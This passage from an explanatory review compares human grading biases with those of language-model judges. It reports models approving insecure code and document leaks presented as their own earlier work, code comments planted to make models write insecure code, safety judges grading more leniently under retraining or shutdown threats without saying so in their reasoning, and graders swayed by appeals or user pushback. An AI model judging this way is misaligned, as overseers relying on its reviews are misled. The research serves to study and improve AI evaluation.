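"Own work" is 1 if the grader made the selection and 0 if another model did, so b is the bonus a grader gives its own work. This bonus was 0.18 points with all ten graders and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Those two gave most selections one of two neighbouring marks, so they barely distinguished good selections from bad ones.

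Chae and colleagues conclude that self-preference disappears under these controls. The evidence supports this for the average grader, but less so for individual graders. When the researchers let the bonus differ between graders and kept all ten, it still averaged 0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.44), with a standard deviation of 0.41 points between graders. Some models seem to have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down, and these opposite biases could cancel out in the average.

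All eight models in the medical study, by contrast, favoured their own unlabelled answers. A written answer contains wording, formatting, reasoning and medical judgment, and a list of prepared sentences lacks most of these. So blind self-preference probably depends on something in the text that the grader rates highly. The grading criteria don't seem to cause it, since self-preference was still 1.26 places when Ansari and colleagues removed them. Self-preference was weaker, at about 0.6 places, when the models ranked consultations with a simulated patient.

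### The effect of calling work the grader's own

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues formed 40 pairs of selections for each grader, with one selection in each pair made by the grader and the other by another model. The grader's blind ratings of the two had to be within 0.25 points overall and within one point on each quality. The grader then rated each selection separately, with a prompt that sometimes called it "your own selection" and sometimes attributed it to "another language model".

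This two-by-two design crosses the true author with the stated author. Half of the labels were false. The table shows the average ratings.

| True author | Label: the grader's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by more than 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. Apart from adjustments for each grader and selection, the regression amounts to

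score = 4.48 + 0.43 × label + 0.02 × author − 0.01 × (label × author)

where "label" and "author" are each 1 for the grader itself and 0 for another model. For the grader's own selection with the correct label, all the terms apply, which gives 4.92. The last term measures whether the label has a different effect on work that really is the grader's own. It is close to zero, so false labels worked as well as true ones. The tiny author term is not further evidence against self-preference, because Chae and colleagues had matched the pairs on the grader's own blind ratings. It mainly shows that the matching worked.

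All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label than under the "other" label, but the gap did not always come from raising the ratings of their own work. Compared with their blind ratings, six models raised their ratings of work labelled as their own and lowered their ratings of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised ratings under the "own" label, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered ratings under the "other" label, by 0.34. A grader might also be treating the label as evidence of quality, like a prestigious author's name, if it expects its own work to be better than an unknown model's.

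Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It also raised ratings for novelty and excitement, but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12.

### Work in the grader's own earlier message

A coding agent that writes a change to a program and then reviews it doesn't need a label, because the change is already in its own part of the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this arrangement affects the review. They had ten models rate code and other actions in three layouts:

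- In a fresh message, the user presents the work at the start of a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn layout, the work appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn layout, the model produces the work and rates it in a single response.

The work and the grader stay the same, so any difference in the ratings comes from the layout.

One experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. GPT-5 wrote code to fix the problems and rated whether each fix was correct, and automated tests showed which fixes worked. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader scores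 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 when the fixes came in a fresh message. When they were in its own turn, its AUROC was 0.92 in the previous-turn layout and 0.89 in the same-turn layout. It therefore put about one pair in 100 in the wrong order with a fresh message, eight with the previous-turn layout and 11 with the same-turn layout.

The AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty fixes rose more than those of working ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have lowered it. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a working fix already rated 9 out of 10 can gain only one more point. Either way, the extra generosity goes mostly to fixes that a reviewer should reject.

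The bias also affected judgments of safety. Khullar and colleagues seeded program files with comments telling the models to write insecure code, and kept the cases where the models obeyed. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when it was in the model's own turn. In simulated office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak was presented in a fresh message, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

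Presenting work as the model's own had the most effect when the model had actually produced it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, its AUROC was 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer who tests a grader on other models' work could therefore miss the problem. Results for essays from other sources were inconsistent. When an essay was presented as the model's own, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated its harmfulness 0.74 points more leniently, but Gemma 3 27B rated it 2.42 points more harshly.

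Letting models reason more before grading didn't reliably reduce their bias toward their own work. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated insecure code, and found no consistent change in the bias. Pombal and colleagues tried the same with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a test of whether answers had followed simple instructions, such as using no commas. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 84% to 92% without reducing its self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in the Qwen models.

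Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend their past choices. They also suggest that developers train models to behave consistently over a conversation, and that it would be inconsistent for a model to call its own recent work faulty. Either explanation would account for why a model can detect a fault in a fresh message but miss the same fault in its own turn.

### Why did labels matter in one study and not the other?

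Khullar and colleagues also tested labels by presenting insecure code in a fresh message and telling the grader that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. They found that average ratings hardly differed and concluded that stating the author doesn't reliably cause the bias. Chae and colleagues, however, concluded that labels alone are enough to cause a bias. The next table shows that these findings disagree less than they seem to.

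| Work graded | Scale | Effect of the label | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story elements | 1 to 7 | 0.43 | 7% |
| Research proposals | 1 to 10 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Insecure code | 0 to 10 | typically under 0.5 | under 5% |

An effect on code as large as the one on research proposals would fit within the differences that Khullar and colleagues treat as minor. They were comparing the effect of labels with the much larger effect of the conversation's layout. Chae and colleagues were testing whether labels had any effect at all, and had 4,800 ratings to help them detect a small one.

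The tasks may explain the rest. Whether a list of story elements deserves a 4 or a 5 is a matter of judgment, so a hint about the author can affect the score, whereas a security flaw is there no matter who wrote the code. The models could also matter, because the two studies used different ones and those used by Chae and colleagues were newer.

When Ansari and colleagues showed the graders the real name of the model that wrote each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. But a model's name also carries a reputation, and a model may not be able to identify its own name, especially if it was trained on text written before its release.

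One experiment could settle the disagreement by having the same models rate both story elements and code on the same scale. It would vary three things independently: who produced the work, whether the work appears in a fresh message or in the grader's own turn, and whether a label attributes it to the grader, to another model or to nobody. If the task explains the disagreement, labels should change the ratings of story elements but not of code. If the choice of models explains it, the newer models should respond to labels on both tasks.

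The researchers would also need to check what each grader believed about the author. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a simple test that asks a model whether the previous message came from itself, the user or the system. Only seven of the 25 models tested recognised their own messages, meaning they answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for those messages than for the others.

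The most informative test would have a model grade its own faulty code, left in its own turn but labeled as another model's work. If the label removes the extra generosity, the bias depends on who is named as the author. If the generosity remains, the cause is more likely to be the conversation itself.

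## Do graders go easier when a low grade would hurt?

The fourth prediction was that graders would give higher grades when a low one would hurt someone. Evidence from schools, workplaces and a controlled experiment strongly supports this for people. For model graders, one study found no effect, and another found an effect that is less certain than its statistics suggest.

### Near misses in New York's exams

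High school students in New York State take the Regents Examinations, which are scored from 0 to 100. A score of 65 in each of five core subjects counts towards a standard diploma, and for some years a 55 counted towards a lesser one. Until 2012 or 2013, depending on the school, teachers marked the exams taken at their own school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines whether these teachers raised scores that would otherwise have fallen just short.

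A single score of 65 doesn't show whether the student earned it, but a large set of scores can reveal how many students didn't. Scores normally form a smooth curve, so about as many students should get 64 as 65. Dee and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores away from the pass marks and used it to predict how many there should be close to them. Lifting a score removes it from just below the pass mark and adds it at or just above the mark, so the researchers averaged the two changes:

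lifted scores = ½ × (scores missing below the pass mark + extra scores at or just above it)

For example, suppose the curve predicts 500 scores between 60 and 64 and 100 scores of 65, but the real numbers are 280 and 320. Then there are 220 fewer scores than predicted just below the pass mark and 220 more at 65, so teachers raised 44% of the scores that would have just failed.

That percentage matches the estimate from 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. Teachers raised about 44% of near misses, which amounted to roughly 6% of all scores.

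In maths and science, almost all the extra scores were at exactly 55 and 65, which is hard to explain as the correction of honest mistakes. State rules did require a second marking of papers in those subjects that scored between 60 and 64, but correcting mistakes would have moved some scores down and others well past 65. Students couldn't have aimed for 55 or 65, because only the graders had the charts for converting points into final scores. The state marked its tests for younger pupils centrally, and those scores showed no such bunching.

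Dee and colleagues found no sign that teachers lifted scores for their own benefit. In an experiment that randomly offered some schools staff bonuses based partly on Regents results, teachers at those schools lifted 41% of near misses, compared with 44% at the others. Lifting was already common before the federal government and the city began to judge schools by these exams, and it was almost as common on optional exams as on those required for graduation. By elimination, the researchers suggest that teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of barely failing. The practice disappeared after teachers from other schools took over the marking.

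The method detects only extra leniency near a pass mark. A teacher who added five points to every paper would shift the whole curve without leaving a gap in it.

### Ratings that decide pay and promotion

Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 studies that varied the purpose of managers' ratings. On average, ratings were 0.25 standard deviations higher when they would decide matters such as pay or promotion than when they served only for research or feedback.

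Performance ratings contain a lot of random error, which makes a difference look smaller when measured in standard deviations. Jawahar and Williams corrected for this by assuming a reliability of 0.60 and dividing the difference of 0.25 by √0.60, which gives 0.32. That is about the same as the gap between Western employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings of them. Three studies supplied 92% of the total sample of 57,775, so Jawahar and Williams weighted every study equally to keep those three from dominating the result.

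The effect was 0.41 in real workplaces but only 0.09 in laboratories. It was 0.41 when raters had watched the people they rated and 0.15 when they had only read a description. These comparisons are tentative because only six of the studies took place in laboratories and only four used written descriptions. The second difference could be due to chance.

If the pattern is real, it suggests that a model grader should show a weak effect. Much like a laboratory participant who reads about an invented employee, a model that reads a file and a sentence about the grade's consequences has no working relationship with the person and won't have to deliver the bad news.

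### A bonus for a stranger

Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, studied ratings that had consequences for workers whose supervisors had no working relationship with them. They paid 780 people on Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to type the text shown in 100 hard-to-read images. Other participants, acting as supervisors, then each rated one anonymous worker from 0 to 100. The rating was meant to match the percentage of images that the worker had typed correctly.

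In the main comparison, each supervisor saw the worker's result on only one of ten pages, along with the average and spread of all workers' scores. Some supervisors learned that the worker would receive a bonus of two cents for every rating point. The researchers paid this bonus, so giving a higher rating cost the supervisors nothing.

Without a bonus, supervisors weren't lenient. Their ratings averaged 43.2, and the workers' true average was 42.6. With a bonus, they rated the same result on the visible page 9.7 points higher, distorting their ratings to give a stranger about 19 cents.

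Kusterer and Sliwka explain this with a model in which a supervisor cares about both the worker's income and the accuracy of the rating. In simplified form, the supervisor's satisfaction with a rating r is

satisfaction = c × v × r − (k ÷ 2) × (r − best estimate)²

Here c is how much the supervisor cares about the worker, v is how much a rating point is worth to the worker, and k is how much the supervisor cares about accuracy. Setting the slope to zero gives the rating the supervisor will choose:

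r = best estimate + (c × v) ÷ k

A bonus increases v, so it should raise every rating by the same amount, whether the worker did well or badly. The data fit this prediction. Paying supervisors for accuracy increases k, which should reduce leniency. In the experiment, these payments removed about two-thirds of the bonus effect.

The model also predicts that a bonus will affect ratings more when supervisors care more about others, because they have a higher c. Kusterer and Sliwka measured this concern by having supervisors divide money between themselves and another worker, but found no evidence that the more generous supervisors responded more strongly to the bonus. These supervisors spent longer on their ratings and were more accurate on average, so concern for others may make people more careful as well as kinder.

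### The same bonus with a model grader

The earlier finding that a bonus made no difference to GPT-5-mini comes from this experiment. Rilke and Sliwka gave the model the same information and instructions as the human supervisors, including the sentence about the bonus.

The bonus changed GPT-5-mini's ratings by −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.10. This is strong evidence against an effect in this setting, because the top of that range is about 1% of the effect on people. When a worker had typed three of the ten visible images correctly, people gave about 35.5 points without a bonus and 45.2 with one. GPT-5-mini gave about 36 in both cases.

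Those 36 points are close to the best possible estimate, which, as with a paper by a well-known author, lies between the direct evidence (30%) and the average for the group (42.5%). GPT-5-mini's ratings almost exactly followed the formula

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the visible page

and came very close to the statistical optimum. People were also close to it on average when there was no bonus, but individual supervisors who saw the same result gave very different ratings. GPT-5-mini's ratings were therefore nearer to workers' true performance than people's were, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one.

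In Kusterer and Sliwka's formula, GPT-5-mini behaves as if it gives no weight to the worker's income (c is zero) or gives it some weight but far more to accuracy (k is very large). The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### When a low score means retraining or shutdown

The positive result comes from Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*. They had three open models judge whether chatbot responses were safe or unsafe: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The models judged the same 1,520 responses under four sets of instructions:

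- The baseline mentioned no consequences.
- The retraining framing warned that models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining.
- The shutdown framing warned that such models would be "decommissioned and permanently removed".
- The deployment framing promised that models with consistently high safety scores would go to millions of users.

Most of the responses were to prompts from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections for testing chatbot safety. Each was a safe and helpful answer, a refusal, an openly harmful answer, or an ambiguous one. One ambiguous answer correctly described which household chemicals react with each other but left out the safety warnings.

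The largest shift on these two benchmarks was in DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts on ambiguous HarmBench answers. It rated 33.1% of these answers unsafe at baseline and 23.3% under the deployment framing, a change of about 15 verdicts out of 150. This probably overstates the true effect, since the largest of many noisy results usually does. Gupta and colleagues also ran this model with some randomness in its output and collected only one verdict per response under each framing, so some verdicts would have changed even with the same instructions.

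The next table averages the full results over the three graders and three framings. A negative change means fewer unsafe verdicts, and so more leniency.

| Type of response | HarmBench: unsafe at baseline | HarmBench: change in points | WildGuard: unsafe at baseline | WildGuard: change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 11% | −2.0 | 3% | +0.2 |
| Ambiguous | 37% | −5.9 | 40% | −1.3 |
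| Refusal | 1% | −0.6 | 1% | 0.0 |
| Openly harmful | 85% | −2.2 | 78% | −0.8 |

Some of this leniency was an improvement, because the graders called fewer safe and helpful answers unsafe. The clearest harm was that they missed slightly more of the openly harmful answers.

Ambiguous answers showed the largest change on both benchmarks, but they may not be much more sensitive to the framing. In the threshold model described earlier, a small shift in the threshold changes more verdicts when more answers lie close to it. On HarmBench, shifting the threshold by 0.12 standard deviations for every type would reduce unsafe verdicts by about 4.4 points on ambiguous answers, 2.1 on safe ones and 2.9 on openly harmful ones. This is fairly close to the observed pattern, so slight leniency toward all three types could explain most of it.

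### How certain is the effect?

Gupta and colleagues divided their results into 72 cells, one for each combination of grader, benchmark, type of response and framing, and report that 58 shifted towards leniency. They reason that if the framings had no effect, each cell would be equally likely to shift either way, and this many lenient shifts would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

This calculation has two faults. First, the 58 include cells that didn't change. The full results contain 46 cells that became more lenient, 10 that stayed the same and 16 that became stricter, so the number that became more lenient or stayed the same is 56, not 58. Six of the unchanged cells couldn't have become more lenient, because the grader had called none of their responses unsafe at baseline.

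The second fault is that the cells aren't independent. Gupta and colleagues compared all three framings with the same baseline verdicts, so if a grader was unusually strict in that one baseline run, all three framings would look lenient. Averaging the three framings leaves 24 comparisons. Graders were more lenient in 17, stricter in five and unchanged in two. By chance alone, 17 or more of the 22 that changed would be lenient about once in 120 times. Even this overstates the certainty somewhat, since all three graders judged the same responses.

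The results also differ between benchmarks. On HarmBench, 11 of the 12 averaged comparisons shift toward leniency and the other shows no change. On WildGuard, six shift toward leniency, five toward strictness and one shows no change. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, depending on the grader and framing, but the overall average in their full results is smaller, at 1.6 points (2.7 on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard). This is reasonable evidence of a small effect on HarmBench but little evidence of one on WildGuard.

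The remaining responses answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 ordinary questions that the study left out of its 72 cells. Here DeepSeek-V3's shift on flawed answers was even larger, with 73.8% called unsafe at baseline and 61.3% under the deployment framing. But it became harsher on refusals, calling 55.0% unsafe at baseline and 66.3% under the shutdown framing. Qwen2.5-72B also became harsher on refusals. A tendency to spare the other model would not by itself explain the harsher grades.

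### Leniency when high scores lead to deployment

All three graders became more lenient on HarmBench under the deployment framing. Gupta and colleagues had expected the framing to make graders stricter, because approving an unsafe model for millions of users would be dangerous. They call the result a paradox and suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important.

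This result is less surprising when compared with human ratings. Jawahar and Williams found that managers rate people more generously when the ratings decide promotions, even though promoting the wrong person can also do harm. Deployment is like a promotion for the model being tested, and a low score would prevent it.

However, concern for the other model doesn't explain the results well. Shutdown is the worst outcome for that model, so such concern should have produced the most leniency there. Across both benchmarks, the average shift was 1.3 points for shutdown, 1.2 for deployment and 2.2 for retraining. DeepSeek-R1-32B also became stricter on all four types of WildGuard response under the deployment framing, even though that framing produced its largest lenient shift on HarmBench.

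The extra text may have changed the verdicts for reasons that had little to do with the consequences. The baseline instructions only told the grader that it was a helpful AI assistant. Each framing added two sentences, which began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and announced an official evaluation. This might make a borderline answer look like part of a test instead of a real danger. The study can't rule this out because it had no control condition that announced an evaluation without consequences.

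### Did the grader conceal its reasons?

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences. They report finding none in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a grader's reasoning can't reveal this bias. If the framing changed about 15 verdicts on the ambiguous HarmBench answers, a grader that reported its reasoning honestly should have mentioned the framing at least 15 times. Earlier experiments with author labels also found influences that graders rarely acknowledged.

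But the search used a short list of terms, including "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "my score". It would have missed a remark such as "this is a safety audit, so I should judge fairly", even though two words in that remark come from the shutdown framing.

The complete absence of matches suggests that the search may have failed, for example because the software didn't save the reasoning. The list included "consequence" and "production", which a grader could easily use when discussing a dangerous act or the manufacture of drugs, so some false matches would be normal in thousands of passages about harmful requests. The full results also list only about 3,460 of this model's 4,560 verdicts. A better test would have people read the reasoning behind the verdicts that changed.

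### Why might the two studies disagree?

If the effect on HarmBench is real, at least three hypotheses could explain why GPT-5-mini showed nothing similar. No experiment has tested them against each other.

The most plausible explanation is that the safety graders had a vaguer standard. They had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" without a definition of either, while GPT-5-mini had to estimate a percentage and its instructions contained everything it needed to calculate a good answer. In Kusterer and Sliwka's formula, a vague standard might act like a low k, because a generous verdict on an ambiguous answer isn't clearly wrong. This would also fit the first prediction, that graders are more generous where standards are vague.

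The human experiment doesn't support the simpler idea that any uncertainty makes graders lenient. When supervisors saw four pages of a worker's typing instead of one, the average rating under a bonus fell only from 51.5 to 50.4, which could easily be chance. But those supervisors always knew what the rating was supposed to measure, and uncertainty about what counts as good work may matter more than uncertainty about how well a worker performed.

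The consequences also differed. In one study a person could receive a small bonus, while in the other a model was mostly threatened with retraining or removal. A threat may have more effect than a bonus, or a model may respond differently when the subject is another model. The weak results for shutdown count against both explanations.

Finally, the graders may differ. GPT-5-mini is newer than the three open models, and its developer may have trained it to ignore irrelevant details in its instructions. Giving all four models both tasks would test this. If the standard explains the difference, all four should ignore the bonus on the typing task and grade ambiguous safety cases more leniently, and a precise definition of "unsafe" should reduce that leniency. If the graders explain it, the framing should not affect GPT-5-mini's grades on either task. The experiment would also need instructions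 that announce an evaluation but attach no consequences to it, because the same leniency there would mean that the stakes were not the cause.

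## Do flattery, liking and argument raise grades?

The fifth prediction was that friendly conversation, flattery and repeated objections would all raise the grade of unchanged work, especially when the grader talks with the author. Some findings about people suggest this. Klimoski and Inks (1990) found that raters inflated their ratings when they had to give feedback face to face. Severin and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers nominated by the applicant gave higher scores than other reviewers.

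The effect of liking is hard to isolate in such data. Applicants may nominate reviewers who admire their kind of research, and managers may like certain employees for their good work. A link between liking and high ratings therefore doesn't prove that the ratings are too high.

### How reviewers respond to authors

Peer review at ICLR provides a large record of what happens when authors can argue with their graders. Authors reply to the first reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers may then change their scores, which run from 1 to 10. The conference's website displays only the latest scores, so Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, used copies of the earlier ones saved when the reviews came out.

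| Year | Scores compared | Raised | Lowered | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26,878 | 17% | 1% | 4.86 | 5.14 |
| 2025 | 46,353 | 23% | 1% | 4.78 | 5.15 |

Most scores stayed the same, but in 2025 reviewers raised about 17 scores for every one they lowered. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, excluded withdrawn papers and looked only at those that reached a decision. Reviewers raised 30% of the scores on those papers in 2025 and lowered 1.5%.

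A rebuttal can justify a higher score, because it may correct a reviewer's mistake or report a new experiment. Kargaran and colleagues found that scores rose more often after rebuttals with evidence than after vague or generic ones, but the best predictors of a change were the reviewer's original score and the other reviewers' scores. Many score changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have written a full reply.

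Arbuzov and colleagues found that in 2025, reviewers raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other scores, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above. If reviewers had simply been moving towards one another, high scores should have fallen about as often as low ones rose.

Authors, like students, have no reason to dispute a grade that is too high. So even a reviewer who responded only to good arguments would hear mostly about mistakes that hurt the author, and would raise more scores than they lowered.

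In 2025, reviewers agreed more after the discussion, with the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rising from 0.15 to 0.33. To find out whether this made the scores more accurate, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores without learning anything new about the paper. They copied each change from a real review that had the same starting score and was a similar distance from the other reviewers' scores. The correlation still rose, to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that were truly among the best 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

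Real rebuttals contain information, so this simulation shows only what conformity would do by itself. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same 882 papers. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. If discussion had corrected many mistakes, the correlation should have risen more.

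### Appeals written into the work

An author who can't talk to the grader can still put an appeal in the work. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether such appeals raise the scores given by 14 model graders. They took questions from six sets of math problems, had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors, and added one of seven kinds of appeal to each solution. The graders scored each solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, which an appeal can't change.

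The table covers the four graders with the fullest results: Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each has results for six collections, which gives 24 cases for every kind of appeal. The averages here include every case, whereas the average gains that Hwang and colleagues highlight leave out cases where the score fell.

| Appeal | Cases where the score rose | Average change, four graders | Average change, GPT-4o |
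|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the grader approved similar work before | 22 of 24 | +3.2% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity: the author's effort deserves a return | 23 of 24 | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Identity: the work matches the grader's own values | 20 of 24 | +1.8% | about 0 |
| Authority: an expert approved the work | 18 of 24 | +1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery: the grader is clever | 16 of 24 | +0.4% | −1.1% |
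| Majority: most people agree with the work | 11 of 24 | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity: the author struggled | 7 of 24 | −1.0% | −1.8% |

Flattery had almost no effect on scores, and pity usually lowered them. The strongest single appeal, consistency, added only about 0.1 points to faulty solutions that already averaged 3.5 out of 5. Combining appeals had a larger effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the grader, consistency and identity together raised scores by 6% to 11%, depending on the collection.

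GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.7% on average across all the appeals, and rose in only 14 of its 42 cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, was much easier to sway. Appeals to consistency, authority and identity raised its scores by nearly 5% on average. But Hwang and colleagues did not find that larger models were generally harder to sway. All the graders date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may respond differently.

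Claims about the quality of the work did not consistently do better than emotional appeals. Reciprocity is an emotional appeal and almost always raised the score, while the claim that most people agreed often lowered it. Appeals to pity may have done badly because they also admitted that the solution might have weaknesses, which gave the grader a reason to look for them.

An answer can also flatter the person who asked the question instead of the grader. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had ranked, rewrote the worse answer to agree with or flatter the user, and removed any such language from the better one. They then counted how often a grader abandoned a correct choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 8% of cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 40%, and Auto-J 13B, a model trained for grading, in 50%.

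Some of these reversals are probably noise, because rewording an answer can change a close verdict in either direction. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones and 291 wrong choices to correct ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

Zhou and colleagues also tested claims about majority opinion, which did more harm than in the mathematics study. When the grader's instructions said that most people preferred the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 44% of its correct choices and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 20%. This may be because the claim in the mathematics study came from the answer's author, who has an obvious interest in the grade, while a grader may treat a statement in its instructions as fact. The two studies also used different tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

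### Arguing with the grader

In a conversation, the person being graded can respond to the grader's verdict. Kim and Khashabi measured how much this matters in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) by presenting the same counterargument in two ways. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. Each then saw another model's reasoning for a different answer, either as a reply from the user or alongside its own answer for comparison. The first answer was right in about half of the cases.

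The table shows how often the models adopted the other answer. It includes two shorter replies that gave the other answer without any reasoning.

| How the other answer was presented | All cases | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| User's reply, with reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| User's reply, formal, no reasoning | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
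| User's reply, blunt assertion | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the argument more often in a reply than in a side-by-side comparison. The reply format made them more likely to accept both good and bad arguments, so it mostly made them yield more rather than judge better. A blunt assertion was the most persuasive, although it contained no more information than the formal reply, which told the model to weigh the other answer against its own analysis.

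These results may be compatible with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models grade work more leniently when it appears in their own earlier messages. In that study, the user only asked for a rating. A model may grade its earlier work leniently when nobody questions it and still abandon that work when the user disagrees.

A student may sway a model just by mentioning an answer, without objecting. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that models' answers in a simulated classroom shifted towards whichever option the student mentioned. On one question, GPT-4.1 nano chose B, C or D depending on how the student asked.

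*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested similar pressure on grading rather than on multiple-choice questions. Nine models judged material such as potentially unsafe chatbot answers, potentially toxic comments and text that an AI might have written. Half of the 14 tasks had two possible verdicts, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and half used ratings from 1 to 5. After each verdict, a scripted user challenged it for up to ten turns by expressing doubt, giving a counterargument, citing an expert or claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed.

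The study's main result is that scripted pushback changed 25% to 71% of verdicts. For ratings, a change meant a move of at least two points. This range matches the results for one challenge, the claim about three reviewers, on tasks with two possible verdicts. The other scripted challenges changed 2% to 47% of verdicts, depending on the task. When another model wrote each new challenge to suit the conversation, 62% to 91% of verdicts changed. Asking again without pressure changed only 2% to 9%, so random variation can't explain these results.

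The researchers had chosen difficult cases, which raised the rates at which verdicts changed. On an ordinary sample from one task, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. Models also differed widely. Averaged over all the challenges, Grok 4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42%. The three steadiest graders were the only three that reasoned before answering, which may have helped them.

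### Yielding is different from generosity

In *Jagged Judges*, pressure from a user did not consistently make graders more generous. Ratings from 1 to 5 mostly moved in the permissive direction, but verdicts with two options mostly became stricter. Part of this difference may come from the initial verdicts, since the user always argued against them and a two-option verdict of "safe" can change only to "unsafe".

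Most changes were also mistakes. Between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted pushback moved away from the correct verdict, and 70% did when a model wrote the challenges. This looks inconsistent with the finding by Kim and Khashabi that models give way more readily when they are wrong. Both can be true, because a good grader has more correct verdicts to lose. If the user disputes every verdict,

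change in accuracy = (1 − a) × w − a × r

where a is the share of verdicts that are right at first, w is the chance that the grader gives up a wrong verdict, and r is the chance that it gives up a right one.

Suppose a challenged grader gives up 66.4% of its wrong verdicts (w) and 45.2% of its right ones (r), the rates for replies with full reasoning. A grader that is right half the time then gains about 11 points of accuracy from being challenged. One that is right 80% of the time loses about 23 points, and 73% of its changes replace a right verdict with a wrong one. Challenges lower accuracy when the grader's initial accuracy is above about 59%. Disputing every verdict therefore harms the most accurate graders most, even though they give up wrong verdicts more easily than right ones.

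Outside experiments, people seldom dispute a verdict that favours them. Suppose a grader passes 60 of 100 essays, the students who wrote the other 40 all object, and the grader reverses 30% of those verdicts, so that 72 essays pass. This grader is not biased towards high grades, since it would also have failed 18 of the first 60 if someone had objected to those passes with equal force. It becomes lenient because only the students who failed object. The same imbalance plausibly explains why ICLR scores rise after rebuttals.

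Students already appeal grades in courses that use language models. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) describes 185 appeals over about 850 papers. Staff reviewed the appeals with the help of language models and changed the grade in 137 of them. Some students complained that they had received no credit for partly correct answers, so many of the changes may have been justified. But students don't appeal to have undeserved marks removed, so even a fair appeals process tends to raise the average grade.

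Persistence can add to the effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they reliably answered correctly. The models adopted a user's wrong opinion more often when it came up over several rounds than in a single round. In *Jagged Judges*, mild doubt changed 14% of two-option verdicts on the first turn and 27% by the tenth. It changed only 0.5% of ratings on the first turn but 12% by the tenth, so a test with a single objection would have missed most of the effect on ratings.

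### When the grader sees other answers

A grader may also face indirect social pressure when it reads several AI agents' discussion of a question before scoring one agent's answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers from 1 to 5, with and without seeing six other responses. Those responses were all correct, all wrong, or evenly split.

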